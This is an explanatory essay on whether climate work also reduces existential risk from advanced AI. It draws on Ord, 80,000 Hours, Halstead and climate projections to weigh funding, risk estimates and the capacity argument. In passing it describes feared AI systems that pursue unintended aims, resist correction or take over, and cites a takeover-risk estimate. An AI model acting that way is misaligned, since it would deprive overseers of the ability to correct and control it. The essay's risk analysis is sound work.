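# Climate change or existential risk first? Whether climate work also reduces the risk from AI

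## What is being ranked, and the terms used

People who want to protect the long-term future disagree about how climate change ranks against other threats, above all the threat from advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The disagreement matters because money and time spent on one cause can't be spent on another. For example, a graduate choosing a job or a donor with $10,000 to give may have to choose between a group that campaigns for lower greenhouse gas emissions and one that researches how to keep AI systems under human control. Most people who focus on the far future recommend the AI group. Some respond with the capacity argument, which is that a world that fails on climate change will have weaker governments and less trust between them, and will handle AI worse as a result, so climate work is partly AI safety work.

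Climate work includes mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air, and adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given amount of warming.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about the graduate's choice often run together three questions:

- Is climate change itself an existential risk, one that could end humanity or ruin its prospects for good?
- Does climate work lower the risk from AI?
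- Where should the next dollar or worker go?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can think warming will never come close to ending civilisation and still believe climate work makes AI safer. Someone else can accept that climate work makes AI safer and still send the graduate to the AI group, because they think direct work on AI does more per person. Even proof that warming could kill everyone would not settle the choice, because the chance might be far smaller than the chance from AI, or so many people might already work on climate that one more would change little.

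Even if warming makes AI more dangerous, a climate donation reduces that danger only if it changes how much the world warms, or how governments deal with one another, before advanced AI arrives.

### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Covid-19 was not an existential catastrophe, although he says it may have killed more than 25 million people.

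*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates the difference with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everyone. The second war is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it is vastly worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours argues, for example, that leaving broken glass in a forest is no less bad if the child who steps on it does so in a hundred years. The case for longtermism also depends on how many people could live in the future. One generation per century for 100 million years would make a million future generations, though 80,000 Hours calls this calculation oversimplified.

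Longtermism does not by itself favour AI over climate change, because warming continues for centuries after the emissions that cause it. *Could climate change lead to the end of civilisation?*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, cites a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, that more than 15 metres of sea level rise by 2300 is possible in the worst emissions scenario. The preference for AI also depends on the judgement that humanity could survive such losses and rebuild, but might not get a second chance with AI.

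### Direct risk, indirect risk and institutional capacity

Direct risk is the chance that a threat causes an existential catastrophe by its own effects. If the world grew too hot to farm and everyone starved, climate change would have caused the catastrophe directly. The 80,000 Hours profile considers heat, rising seas and failing harvests, and concludes that none is likely to lead to extinction.

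Indirect risk is the chance that a threat leads to an existential catastrophe by making another threat worse. For instance, drought might worsen relations between two nuclear powers and lead to a war, which might cause a catastrophe that the drought could not cause on its own. The profile lists war between great powers, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI among the threats that warming could make worse, and it treats these indirect routes as the main way climate change could threaten humanity's survival.

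An existential risk factor is something that raises existential risk from other sources. Great-power conflict is the standard example. Ord argues that the war in Ukraine, though not itself a threat to humanity's survival, brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. It also left the United States and Russia on terrible terms just when they needed to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. People who make the capacity argument hold that climate change, or a botched response to it, similarly raises existential risk from AI.

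They expect it to damage institutional capacity, the ability of governments and international bodies to notice a threat, agree on a response, pay for it and carry it out. Covid-19 tested this ability, with mixed results. Before the pandemic, Ord had a very high regard for the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but he came to think that neither had lived up to it. He passes on a hypothesis that both had the necessary skills a generation ago and lost them through decades of disuse. Countries and parties cooperated for a few months and then split along the usual lines. Spending on defence against the next pandemic stayed weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. Yet scientists and companies had several vaccines ready within a year, when most experts had expected to wait at least two.

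So a society can be good at one part of the job and bad at another, which complicates any claim that climate change raises or lowers capacity uniformly. The hypothesis about disuse implies that institutions keep their abilities by using them, but it is only a hypothesis, and it concerns health agencies.

### What people fear from advanced AI

"AI risk" means the existential risk from advanced AI. One fear is loss of control, where developers build a system that plans better than people do, pursues aims nobody intended and resists correction. Another is misuse, such as Ord's example of a language model that teaches people how to engineer and release a pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will. 80,000 Hours also fears that dictators or others could use AI to concentrate power, perhaps permanently. Ord thinks competition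 makes all of these risks worse, because companies racing to build the most capable system have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the race has spread from a few laboratories to the world's largest companies. Governments could slow the race, set rules for testing or agree on limits with one another, and institutional capacity would help them do so.

### How much warming to expect

Ord splits the damage from climate change into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes and how much harm the warming does. Temperature projections cover emissions and warming but not harm, which is debated separately. The usual benchmark is a "current policies" scenario, in which governments keep their existing measures and add no more. Warming figures are for 2100, relative to the pre-industrial climate.

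*An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, a late 2024 preprint by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, reviewed five years of such studies and found a median warming of 2.7°C. Allowing for uncertainty about both emissions and the climate's response widened the range to 1.9–3.7°C, and the upper bounds of some studies reached 4.4°C. In *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (Skeptical Science, 2025), he compared new projections from six groups, whose central estimates ran from 2.4 to 2.9°C.

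The 2026 figures are much the same. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C. That is up from 2.6°C, mostly because of better data and refined projections; new policy contributed little. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave the same figure, down from 3.1°C the year before.

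The journalist Seth Borenstein (2026) quoted 2.6°C from another UN report in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'*, weeks before the latest UNEP assessment. Much of the gap probably comes from how each organisation reports its results. UNEP's headline numbers usually give the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives the median, which warming has an even chance of exceeding. This choice can easily change a figure by 0.2°C.

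These numbers have fallen. The policies in place in 2014 pointed to about 3.9°C of warming, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*. Researchers have since dropped the old worst-case scenario, and ScienceAlert reports that the new high-end scenarios reach up to 3.5°C.

For existential risk, the upper tail of the warming estimates matters more than the middle. Hausfather writes that warming of 4°C or more is hard to rule out under current policies, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimates assume, or warming may release more carbon from soils and forests. He gives no probability, but Climate Action Tracker's figures allow a rough estimate. Its *CAT Thermometer* gives a median of 2.6°C and a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and go no further.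 If the uncertainty under current policies is proportionally the same around a median of 2.7°C, and follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the chance of more than 4°C is about 4 or 5%. A fatter or thinner tail would change that estimate a good deal.

The climate models themselves are a larger source of doubt. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a study led by Gergana Gyuleva at ETH Zurich. Earlier researchers had compared models with the temperature record from 1981 to 2014 and given lower ratings to those that showed too much warming. Gyuleva's team found that natural variability had held temperatures down in those years. After correcting for this and checking the models against satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the atmosphere, the team concluded that a given path of emissions will cause about 25% more warming than previously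 estimated. That would raise 2.7°C to about 3.4°C and, using the same rough method as before, put the chance of more than 4°C at a little over 20%. Gyuleva says the result needs confirming from other sources, and at least one outside scientist doubts that the satellite trends are a good test of models.

Policy will also change over 75 years. Hausfather thought it much more likely that emissions would fall below the current-policy path than that governments would leave their measures unchanged. However, Climate Action Tracker's 2026 update describes five years of stalled progress and rapid rollbacks in the United States, Canada and New Zealand.

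### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Most longtermists who compare causes use three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives relative to its size. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Together they estimate what a donor wants to know:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

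The terms on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is included because a dollar is a bigger share of a small budget than of a large one, and because people who start early tend to take the easiest and most useful jobs. 80,000 Hours applies this to careers, saying that, other things equal, the 100,000th person to work on a problem will probably achieve less than the 100th.

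The result is a ranking at the margin, which compares how much good the next dollar or worker would do on each problem, given what everyone else already does. It can differ sharply from a ranking of how much the problems matter in total. For example, suppose two hypothetical problems are equally tractable, but problem A does ten times as much harm as problem B and receives a thousand times as much money. The next dollar would do a hundred times as much good on B, even though eliminating A would do more good than eliminating B. The marginal ranking can also change as funding shifts. If enough money moved from A to B that A had only ten times B's budget, the next dollar would do equal good on either.

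Someone can therefore rank climate change low on such a list and still think the world spends too little on it. In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category and placed it beside global health, but said that more resources should generally go to the problem. It made the move partly because so many others were already working on climate change, with some success. It also said it was confident that its list was wrong somewhere.

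The formula has weaknesses that affect the choice between climate and AI. It assumes that returns diminish smoothly, which may be false where success depends on a threshold, such as the last few votes needed to pass a law. It averages over a whole problem, but some areas of climate work get far less attention than others. It also ignores a person's training, which may rightly lead a climate scientist to choose differently from a graduate with no speciality.

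A further difficulty is the capacity argument, that money spent on one problem also helps to solve another. The 80,000 Hours profile accounts for this by adding indirect risk to the scale of climate change, which narrows the gap with other threats without closing it. Anyone who uses this method still has to compare how much AI safety a dollar buys through climate work with how much it buys when spent on AI safety directly.

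## The case for putting AI and other direct threats first

Toby Ord, William MacAskill, John Halstead and the staff of 80,000 Hours have made much of the case for ranking AI above climate change. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be, because they know one another's work well. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, Ord has advised it, and Halstead wrote a book-length report on climate change as research for MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*.

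None of them thinks the world does too much about climate change. Halstead helped set up a climate fund that has moved millions of dollars to charities, and in his book MacAskill treats clean energy innovation as a benchmark that other work for the long-term future has to beat. They think work on AI beats it, because AI is much more likely to end humanity and far fewer people are trying to prevent that. They say much the same about engineered pandemics.

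### Why warming alone would probably not end humanity

Warming could end humanity directly only if it made the whole planet unliveable faster than people could adapt. In *Could climate change lead to the end of civilisation?*, 80,000 Hours therefore starts from the worst case, in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever extract. The highest estimate it found was 2,860 gigatonnes of carbon. Burning that much would probably warm the planet by about 7°C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9°C by 2100. Clouds that shade the oceans might also break up once carbon dioxide reached about three times today's level, which one study found would add another 8°C. Many scientists think the model behind that study is too simple, but 80,000 Hours still takes about 13°C as its extreme case. Halstead finds it hard to imagine the world burning all this fuel, because coal extraction technology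 would have to improve greatly while progress on clean energy slowed dramatically.

With 12°C of warming, most of the land where people now live would be too hot to survive on at least a few days a year. With 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and about half the year in regions that are now temperate. People would have to rely on air conditioning and better buildings, and many would have to move. But the warming would take decades, and 80,000 Hours argues that a large part of the Earth's land would stay habitable even if nobody adapted.

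The IPCC projects that the sea will rise by about one metre by 2100 with 5°C of warming, and by up to two metres in the worst case. If all the polar ice melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry and the melting would take centuries. Cities can also cope with a fairly fast rise, as Tokyo did when it sank by about four metres relative to the sea during the 20th century. Halstead worries more about the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could add around five metres in 100 years. That would probably flood many crowded Asian cities, which would be a disaster for them but would not threaten people inland.

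More than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate. One expert told 80,000 Hours that 13°C would probably kill hundreds of millions of people through drought and failed harvests. With less warming, the effects vary by crop and region. The charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that 5°C would raise wheat yields in temperate regions by about 18%, because the growing season would be longer, but cut maize yields near the equator by about 24%, which could cause famine there. He also notes that crop yields have roughly tripled since 1961 while the planet warmed. If farming keeps improving, even a 30% loss to climate change would probably leave yields well above today's.

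Todd makes the same argument about incomes. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be about six times richer than people today. A 30% loss from climate change, at the pessimistic end of estimates, would leave them 4.2 times richer.

These are averages, and a society can starve in a bad year even if its average harvest is rising. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raised this objection in an online discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile in 2022. He said the danger was sudden shocks to the food supply, which could lead to migration, unrest and conflict. Halstead replied that the shocks researchers expect are no larger than those in a typical decade, such as the steep rise in food prices between 2004 and 2011. His reply is a good answer to the claim that food shocks would end civilisation, but a weaker one to the claim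 that they would destabilise governments, since food prices can do that without anyone running out of food.

The most obvious way for warming to kill everyone is a runaway greenhouse effect, which probably happened on Venus. Heat evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and the cycle continues until the oceans are gone. According to Halstead, models suggest this would take a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million. 80,000 Hours estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuel would bring the concentration to about 2,000. Even that estimate looks too high, because 3,000 gigatonnes of carbon would add only about 1,400 parts per million if all of it stayed in the air. Halstead adds that the Earth has been more than 17°C hotter in the past without a runaway effect.

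Ord was a little less reassured when he looked into this for his 2020 book *The Precipice*. As he told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he found a paper in *Nature* that ruled out a runaway effect at any level of carbon dioxide. But scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse" effect, which would not boil the oceans away but could still add about 40°C. He said this probably can't happen either, though some models suggest it might.

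This group worries less about slower feedbacks. Large amounts of methane lie frozen under the sea floor, but the IPCC expects any release to take centuries or millennia. 80,000 Hours estimates that thawing permafrost could add about one degree of warming in the worst scenarios.

Scientists could have missed something. 80,000 Hours replies that the IPCC's ranges already allow for unknown effects, and that errors in many separate lines of evidence are unlikely to all point the same way. It concedes that this reasoning gets weaker as emissions move further outside the range scientists have studied. The ETH Zurich study may have found one such error, but correcting for it would still leave the central projection for 2100 far below the temperatures discussed here.

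The case for putting AI first also depends on showing that warming would not cause a permanent collapse short of extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is very unlikely to kill more than a billion people, and that the deaths would probably be spread over a century or so. People could adapt as the damage grew, which they could not do in a nuclear war. But whatever the temperature, using up the easily reached fossil fuels would make it harder for the survivors of some other catastrophe to rebuild an industrial economy.

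### The estimates

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war. When Wiblin and colleagues asked how he arrived at the AI figure, he said there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

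80,000 Hours first estimated that climate change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of directly causing extinction, and guessed that the indirect risk was at most ten times that, or 1 in 1,000. It later lowered its estimates to less than 1 in 1,000,000 for the direct risk and about 1 in 10,000 for the indirect risk.

Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get that above 1 in 1,000. He warned that almost no research exists on many of the quantities in his model of indirect risk, and that its numbers could look more precise than they are.

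Hilton, the former 80,000 Hours analyst who wrote the climate profile, considers 1 in 10,000 a reasonable estimate of the existential risk that climate change adds indirectly. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 10,000 directly and 1 in 1,000 indirectly. If climate change were responsible for 1% of that, it would add roughly 1 in 100,000, and war between great powers and other routes would add more. He adds that each route requires several unlikely things to happen in turn, and that most of the resulting disasters would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. His own estimate of the existential risk from AI is about 1%.

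| Source | Date | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | 1 in 1,000, not split into direct and indirect | 1 in 10 |
| 80,000 Hours, first version | 2022 | Direct: 1 in 10,000. Indirect: at most 1 in 1,000 | No figure in the climate profile |
| Halstead | 2022 | Direct: at most about 1 in 100,000. Indirect: about 1 in 100,000 | No figure of his own; cites a survey of AI researchers implying about 4% |
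| 80,000 Hours, later version | By 2024 | Direct: under 1 in 1,000,000. Indirect: about 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 (Hilton's personal estimate) |
| Ord | 2024 | Lower than in 2020, no new figure | Mixed changes, no clear direction |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because Ord and Halstead estimate existential catastrophe, 80,000 Hours mostly estimates extinction, and the time periods differ. Critics also doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on such events. Still, the ranking stays the same despite large disagreements about the numbers. Hilton's figures for climate change and AI are both about a tenth of Ord's, so both men treat AI as roughly 100 times more dangerous. To reverse the order, someone would have to think they were badly wrong about one risk in particular, rather than too pessimistic or optimistic in general.

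In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave two reasons why he has become less concerned about climate change since 2020. One is that emissions are lower than people had feared. Many of the most alarming predictions assumed RCP 8.5, the highest of the original four standard emissions paths used by climate scientists. Ord says the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the two lowest. This matters even though emissions are still much too high, because the worst outcomes contribute much of the existential risk.

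His other reason concerns climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Without feedbacks the warming would be about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds raise it by an uncertain amount. When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's likely range was 1.5–4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance that the true figure was higher. He says a lot of the existential risk came from that possibility. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C and now thinks there is a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

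Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the danger, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Further research can reverse the sensitivity finding. If the ETH Zurich result holds up, some of the reassurance Ord took from the narrower range will disappear, though his point about emissions will stand.

### How neglected each problem is

The group's other main argument is that climate change already gets far more money and attention. Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research organisation that tracks climate finance, found that governments, companies and households invested more than $2 trillion in cutting emissions and adapting to warming in 2024, and estimates $2.1 trillion for 2025. In 2022, 80,000 Hours cited a figure of about $640 billion, and in 2024 it cited $1.265 trillion.

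Growth in climate finance has slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2–3% in 2025, and the total is well short of what is needed. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026) gives $6.2 trillion a year as the lowest estimate of the investment required.

AI safety gets far less money than climate work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated in November, lists the main charitable funders. Their grants total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. The 2026 total overstates spending on AI safety, because $1 billion of it is from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and also covers other catastrophic risks. Some money is also counted twice because one funder passed it to another. But the list leaves out the safety research that AI companies do themselves.

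The $2.1 trillion for climate change is more than 3,000 times the $570 million, but this ratio is a poor guide for donors because most climate finance is investment, not charity. Households alone spent $332 billion in 2024 on things like electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels, often because they expected to save money. This spending reduces emissions, so it belongs in any account of how well the world is handling climate change. But it doesn't use up the opportunities open to donors, such as funding a campaign for better climate policy.

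Charitable spending gives a fairer comparison. Todd puts climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, about 11 to 18 times the 2025 total for AI safety but only about three to five times the total expected for 2026. Earlier figures in the 80,000 Hours climate profile were $5–10 billion for climate philanthropy and $10–50 million for reducing risks from AI, a ratio of at least 100 to one. The sources define AI safety differently, so the ratios are not exactly comparable, but the old one now overstates the gap.

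Even with the smaller funding gap, the comparison favours AI if Ord is right about the risks. Under the formula for comparing problems, a hundredfold difference in risk is multiplied by a three- to eighteenfold difference in charitable funding, so an extra dollar spent on AI would remove roughly 300 to 1,800 times as much existential risk as one spent on climate change. This assumes that the two problems are equally tractable and counts no other benefits. Most of the difference now comes from the risk estimates, so the case depends on them more than it did a few years ago.

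The gap in funding could close. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled the effect of the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic, another leading AI company, turning their shares into donations. In the central scenario, annual funding for AI safety would rise from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, about as much as climate philanthropy receives. Chuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. The figures also depend on how AI safety funding is defined, since the model's 2025 baseline is $0.22 billion, less than half the total from Manifund's list.

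In the same scenario, the field can use only $0.92 billion of that money well in 2028 and can't absorb the full amount until 2033, because it lacks the people and organisations to spend it. Money for AI safety could therefore become plentiful while workers remain scarce. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and preventing harm when they don't). Millions of people work on climate change. The shortage of people gives a graduate a stronger reason to choose AI than the shortage of money gives a donor, so the two might reach different conclusions.

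### Why 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its list

80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category in October 2024 and gave four main reasons. Climate change was much less neglected than the other problems on the list. Governments and companies had already made substantial progress on it. Warming of more than 4°C looked less likely than before. The warming that was still likely threatened human survival much less than AI, pandemics or nuclear war did.

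80,000 Hours placed climate change beside global health because the expected harm was similar in size. The World Health Organization projected 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. A study by R. Daniel Bressler estimated 9 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 2.4°C, and 83 million if it reached 4.1°C. Tuberculosis killed about 1.28 million people in 2022. Bressler counted only deaths from heat, so floods, failed harvests and unrest could push the total higher. 80,000 Hours did not put much confidence in any single projection, but thought that together they suggested climate change was one of the great health problems rather than a threat of extinction.

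80,000 Hours also conceded that climate work has an advantage, because people can tell whether it is succeeding by tracking emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI safety. Several climate policies also have a record of success. For example, German subsidies helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours judged that this did not make up for the differences in scale and neglectedness, but it did not quantify how much more tractable climate change was.

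Timing was a further problem for young people considering climate work. Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that the next 10–15 years could largely determine the course of policy, technology and emissions. People usually do their best work after at least a decade in a field, so a graduate who started now might reach that point after the best opportunities had passed.

The 2024 decision rested partly on 80,000 Hours' forecast that climate change would stay well funded even if Donald Trump won the US election that November and federal support fell. The forecast has held so far. Climate Policy Initiative estimates that total climate finance grew slightly in 2025, although international public funding had already fallen by 6% in 2024.

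Climate change has stayed near the bottom of the list since then. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) replaced the charity's categories with a single ranking and added more problems related to AI. The list reprinted in Small Wars Journal (January 2026) has power-seeking AI first, extreme concentration of power second, engineered pandemics third and climate change ninth of nine. The list contains only problems that 80,000 Hours considers among the most pressing in the world, so last place is less dismissive than it sounds.

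### Should people tackle threats directly?

Climate work might still be a good way to reduce other risks, but 80,000 Hours argues that "tackling threats as directly as possible is usually a good heuristic". Someone worried that warming will lead to a war between great powers could try to limit warming, or could work on preventing accidental nuclear launches or improving relations between the countries concerned. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate work might be the better option but doubts it, especially since climate work already gets so much money. Halstead also thinks that working on relations between the United States and China, or between India and Pakistan, is a better way to prevent a great-power war than working on climate change.

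In the first version of its climate profile, 80,000 Hours defended putting direct threats first by comparing the world to a company. If many of a company's products are failing for different reasons, the underlying problem may be its culture, and fixing that may be more efficient than fixing each product. But 80,000 Hours argued that humanity could go extinct in only a few ways, so people can work on each of them directly. The comparison supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because 80,000 Hours also thinks warming could worsen war, pandemics and AI risk all at once, which would make it a common cause like the company's culture.

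Halstead also argues, without relying on the rule, that AI and pandemics have indirect effects, and that a threat that is more dangerous directly will usually be more dangerous indirectly. If many people could make biological weapons, for example, countries might repeatedly shut down trade and travel, and governments might watch their citizens much more closely. He thinks this would do far more damage to world politics than climate change would. A fair comparison would therefore count the indirect risk from AI as well as from climate change. Anyone who ranks climate change first has to believe that its indirect effects exceed those of the other threats by enough to outweigh their greater direct risk.

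When the 80,000 Hours profile came out in 2022, Ackva objected that it had no basis for claiming that the indirect risk from climate change was at most ten times the direct risk. Something could have almost no chance of killing everyone by itself and still make other threats much worse. He seems to be right. When 80,000 Hours later cut its direct estimate by a factor of 100, it cut its indirect estimate by only a factor of ten, so the indirect risk became about 100 times the direct risk. Ord's figures for other threats don't follow a fixed ratio either. He gave nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but told Wiblin and colleagues that great-power war effectively adds more than one percentage point of risk, mostly by making other dangers worse.

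Hilton's later calculation avoids this problem because it starts from the risk of nuclear war and estimates how much of that risk climate change might cause. The result depends on his figure of 1%, which is only a guess, though it is a guess about the relevant quantity.

Ackva also challenged the assumption that direct work is more effective. He gave what he called an extreme example, in which the outcome of advanced AI depends entirely on the state of world politics in 2035, so technical research on AI safety achieves nothing. This shows that we can't judge how effective work will be by how direct it is, but not that people should work on climate change. If world politics decided the outcome, a donor could pay for diplomacy between the United States and China, which would still be more direct than cutting emissions.

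Halstead replied that he had never seen anyone argue that climate work was the best way to reduce the risk from AI or pandemics. He also thought climate change had little to do with the wars that people most fear. The usual explanations for a war between the United States and China or Russia are a rising power overtaking an established one, commitments to defend places such as Taiwan, and false alarms about a nuclear attack. He said climate change might make things slightly worse, but so might almost any bad policy, such as India underpricing water or Sri Lanka banning chemical fertiliser. In his view, the case for climate work has to show that climate change is a large enough risk factor to change the ranking, not just that it is a risk factor.

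Belfield questioned whether direct and indirect risks can be clearly separated. He preferred to treat nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as roughly equal in importance, then look for neglected and solvable work within each. He also pointed to research on measures that reduce several risks at once. He suggested that a heatwave in South Asia could ruin harvests, drive people across borders and raise tensions between India and Pakistan until one of them used nuclear weapons by accident. Halstead accepted that climate change could add to the tension but said there was no evidence that it had caused a war between states. Belfield's group of equal threats did not include AI, as another participant noticed, so even his view does not treat climate change as equal in importance to AI.

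Ackva said he had never argued that people should work on climate change to prevent pandemics, and he agreed that 80,000 Hours' conclusion might be roughly right. But he thought 80,000 Hours was too confident about indirect risks, given how little anyone had studied them. For instance, people who blamed rich countries for climate damage might turn to bioterrorism, or instability might spread through South Asia. Halstead thought there were many better ways to prevent bioterrorism than reducing climate injustice.

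## The case that climate work protects our ability to handle AI

Supporters of the capacity argument say that climate work reduces AI risk somewhat, and that people who put AI first have underestimated this benefit. They rarely call climate work the best way to reduce AI risk, a stronger claim that Halstead said he had never seen anyone make.

An early version of this argument appeared in *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The post suggested that governments coping with more than 4°C of warming would face so much pressure at home that they might struggle to agree on treaties about disarmament or dangerous new technology. Its author agreed with Halstead that warming was probably not an existential risk on its own, but thought it could make other risks worse.

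Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Handling AI well takes capable governments that cooperate with one another.
2. A botched climate response, meaning one that fails to limit the harm from warming or that breeds conflict and mistrust, would make governments less capable or less cooperative.
3. Climate work makes a botched response less likely.
4. So climate work lowers AI risk.

According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort, and about 7% if countries reach a strong, enforced agreement to slow down. He has since revised his estimates and now expects a smaller reduction, part of which would come from giving technical researchers more time. Still, if he is even roughly right, anything that prevents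 such an agreement is very dangerous.

But governments also have to want an agreement. A government can have skilled staff and good relations with its rivals and still choose not to regulate AI. A capable government that distrusts its rivals might make things worse by competing more effectively in an AI race. Climate work therefore has to protect cooperation between governments as well as their competence.

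The steps don't quite guarantee the conclusion. Climate work could make a botched response to AI less likely and still raise AI risk in another way, such as by drawing talented people away from AI policy. It also has to take effect before advanced AI arrives. And the conclusion is only that climate work reduces AI risk, which 80,000 Hours already accepts. The disagreement is mostly about how much.

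People who make the argument have three different processes in mind:

- Damage: floods, droughts and failed harvests absorb money and attention that governments need for dealing with AI.
- Response: disputes over blame, compensation, migration or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) destroy trust between countries.
- Practice: success on climate change builds institutions and habits that governments can use for AI.

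The practice version replaces the second step because it relies on what governments gain from success instead of what they lose from failure. A policy can also help with one process and not another. If solar panels and batteries became so cheap that emissions fell without new treaties, the world would avoid much of the damage and many of the disputes, but diplomats would get little practice. If rich countries forced poor ones to cut emissions, they would limit the damage but make the disputes worse.

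### Disasters that absorb money and attention

The damage version is easiest to see in an extreme case, such as the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat to northern latitudes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, compares such a collapse to Brexit, which consumed much of the British government's capacity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what people here mean by advanced AI.) A collapse would do the same to a whole continent, more intensely and for decades. If crops or insurance markets failed while countries were racing to build the best AI, those countries would find it harder to cooperate. The post adds that the effects would build slowly. If Europe began to cool when one generation of ChatGPT came out, the worst might not arrive until three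 or four generations later.

Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023), in *Derailment risk*, explain how this kind of diversion could reinforce itself. They use "work" to mean what societies put into environmental action, including labour, money, materials, time and attention. Extreme heat makes workers less productive. Failed harvests cause poverty and migration, and governments may respond by banning food exports, which spreads the shortage to other countries. Each of these problems takes work away from cutting emissions, so the planet warms further and the problems get worse. Derailment risk is the risk that this cycle stops societies from stabilising the climate.

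Their main example is also the AMOC. They cite an OECD study which found that its collapse, combined with 2.5°C of warming, would eliminate about half of the remaining land suitable for wheat and maize. Governments would have to put feeding people ahead of climate policy. The IPCC has only medium confidence that the AMOC won't collapse abruptly before 2100. One study predicted a collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

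Laybourn and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their reasoning is easy to extend to it. If disasters can take attention away from climate policy, which deals with their cause, they can presumably take it away from AI policy, which is unrelated to them. Regulating AI costs very little compared with rebuilding a flooded region, so a disaster is unlikely to leave an AI regulator without money. It could more easily use up the time of presidents, ministers and legislators, who can only deal with a few emergencies at once.

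Laybourn and colleagues assume that climate damage reduces the work available, but they mark its effect on political support for climate action as ambiguous. Migration and inequality might strengthen authoritarian nationalists who oppose cooperation, or a disaster might shock voters into demanding action. Laybourn and colleagues found too little research to say which effect is larger. As an example of the first, Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, cites the Spanish party Vox, which denies climate change and gained support after the 2024 floods in Valencia.

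The Strategic Climate Risks Initiative (SCRI) later led a project on derailment risk that included twenty workshops with hundreds of experts and practitioners. SCRI's *Managing Derailment Risk* calls the project the first systematic attempt to theorise the cycle. Workshops are a good way to find possible causes of derailment, but they can't show how often it happens. If researchers don't know whether disasters help or hurt support for climate policy, they have even less basis for predicting how disasters would affect support for AI policy.

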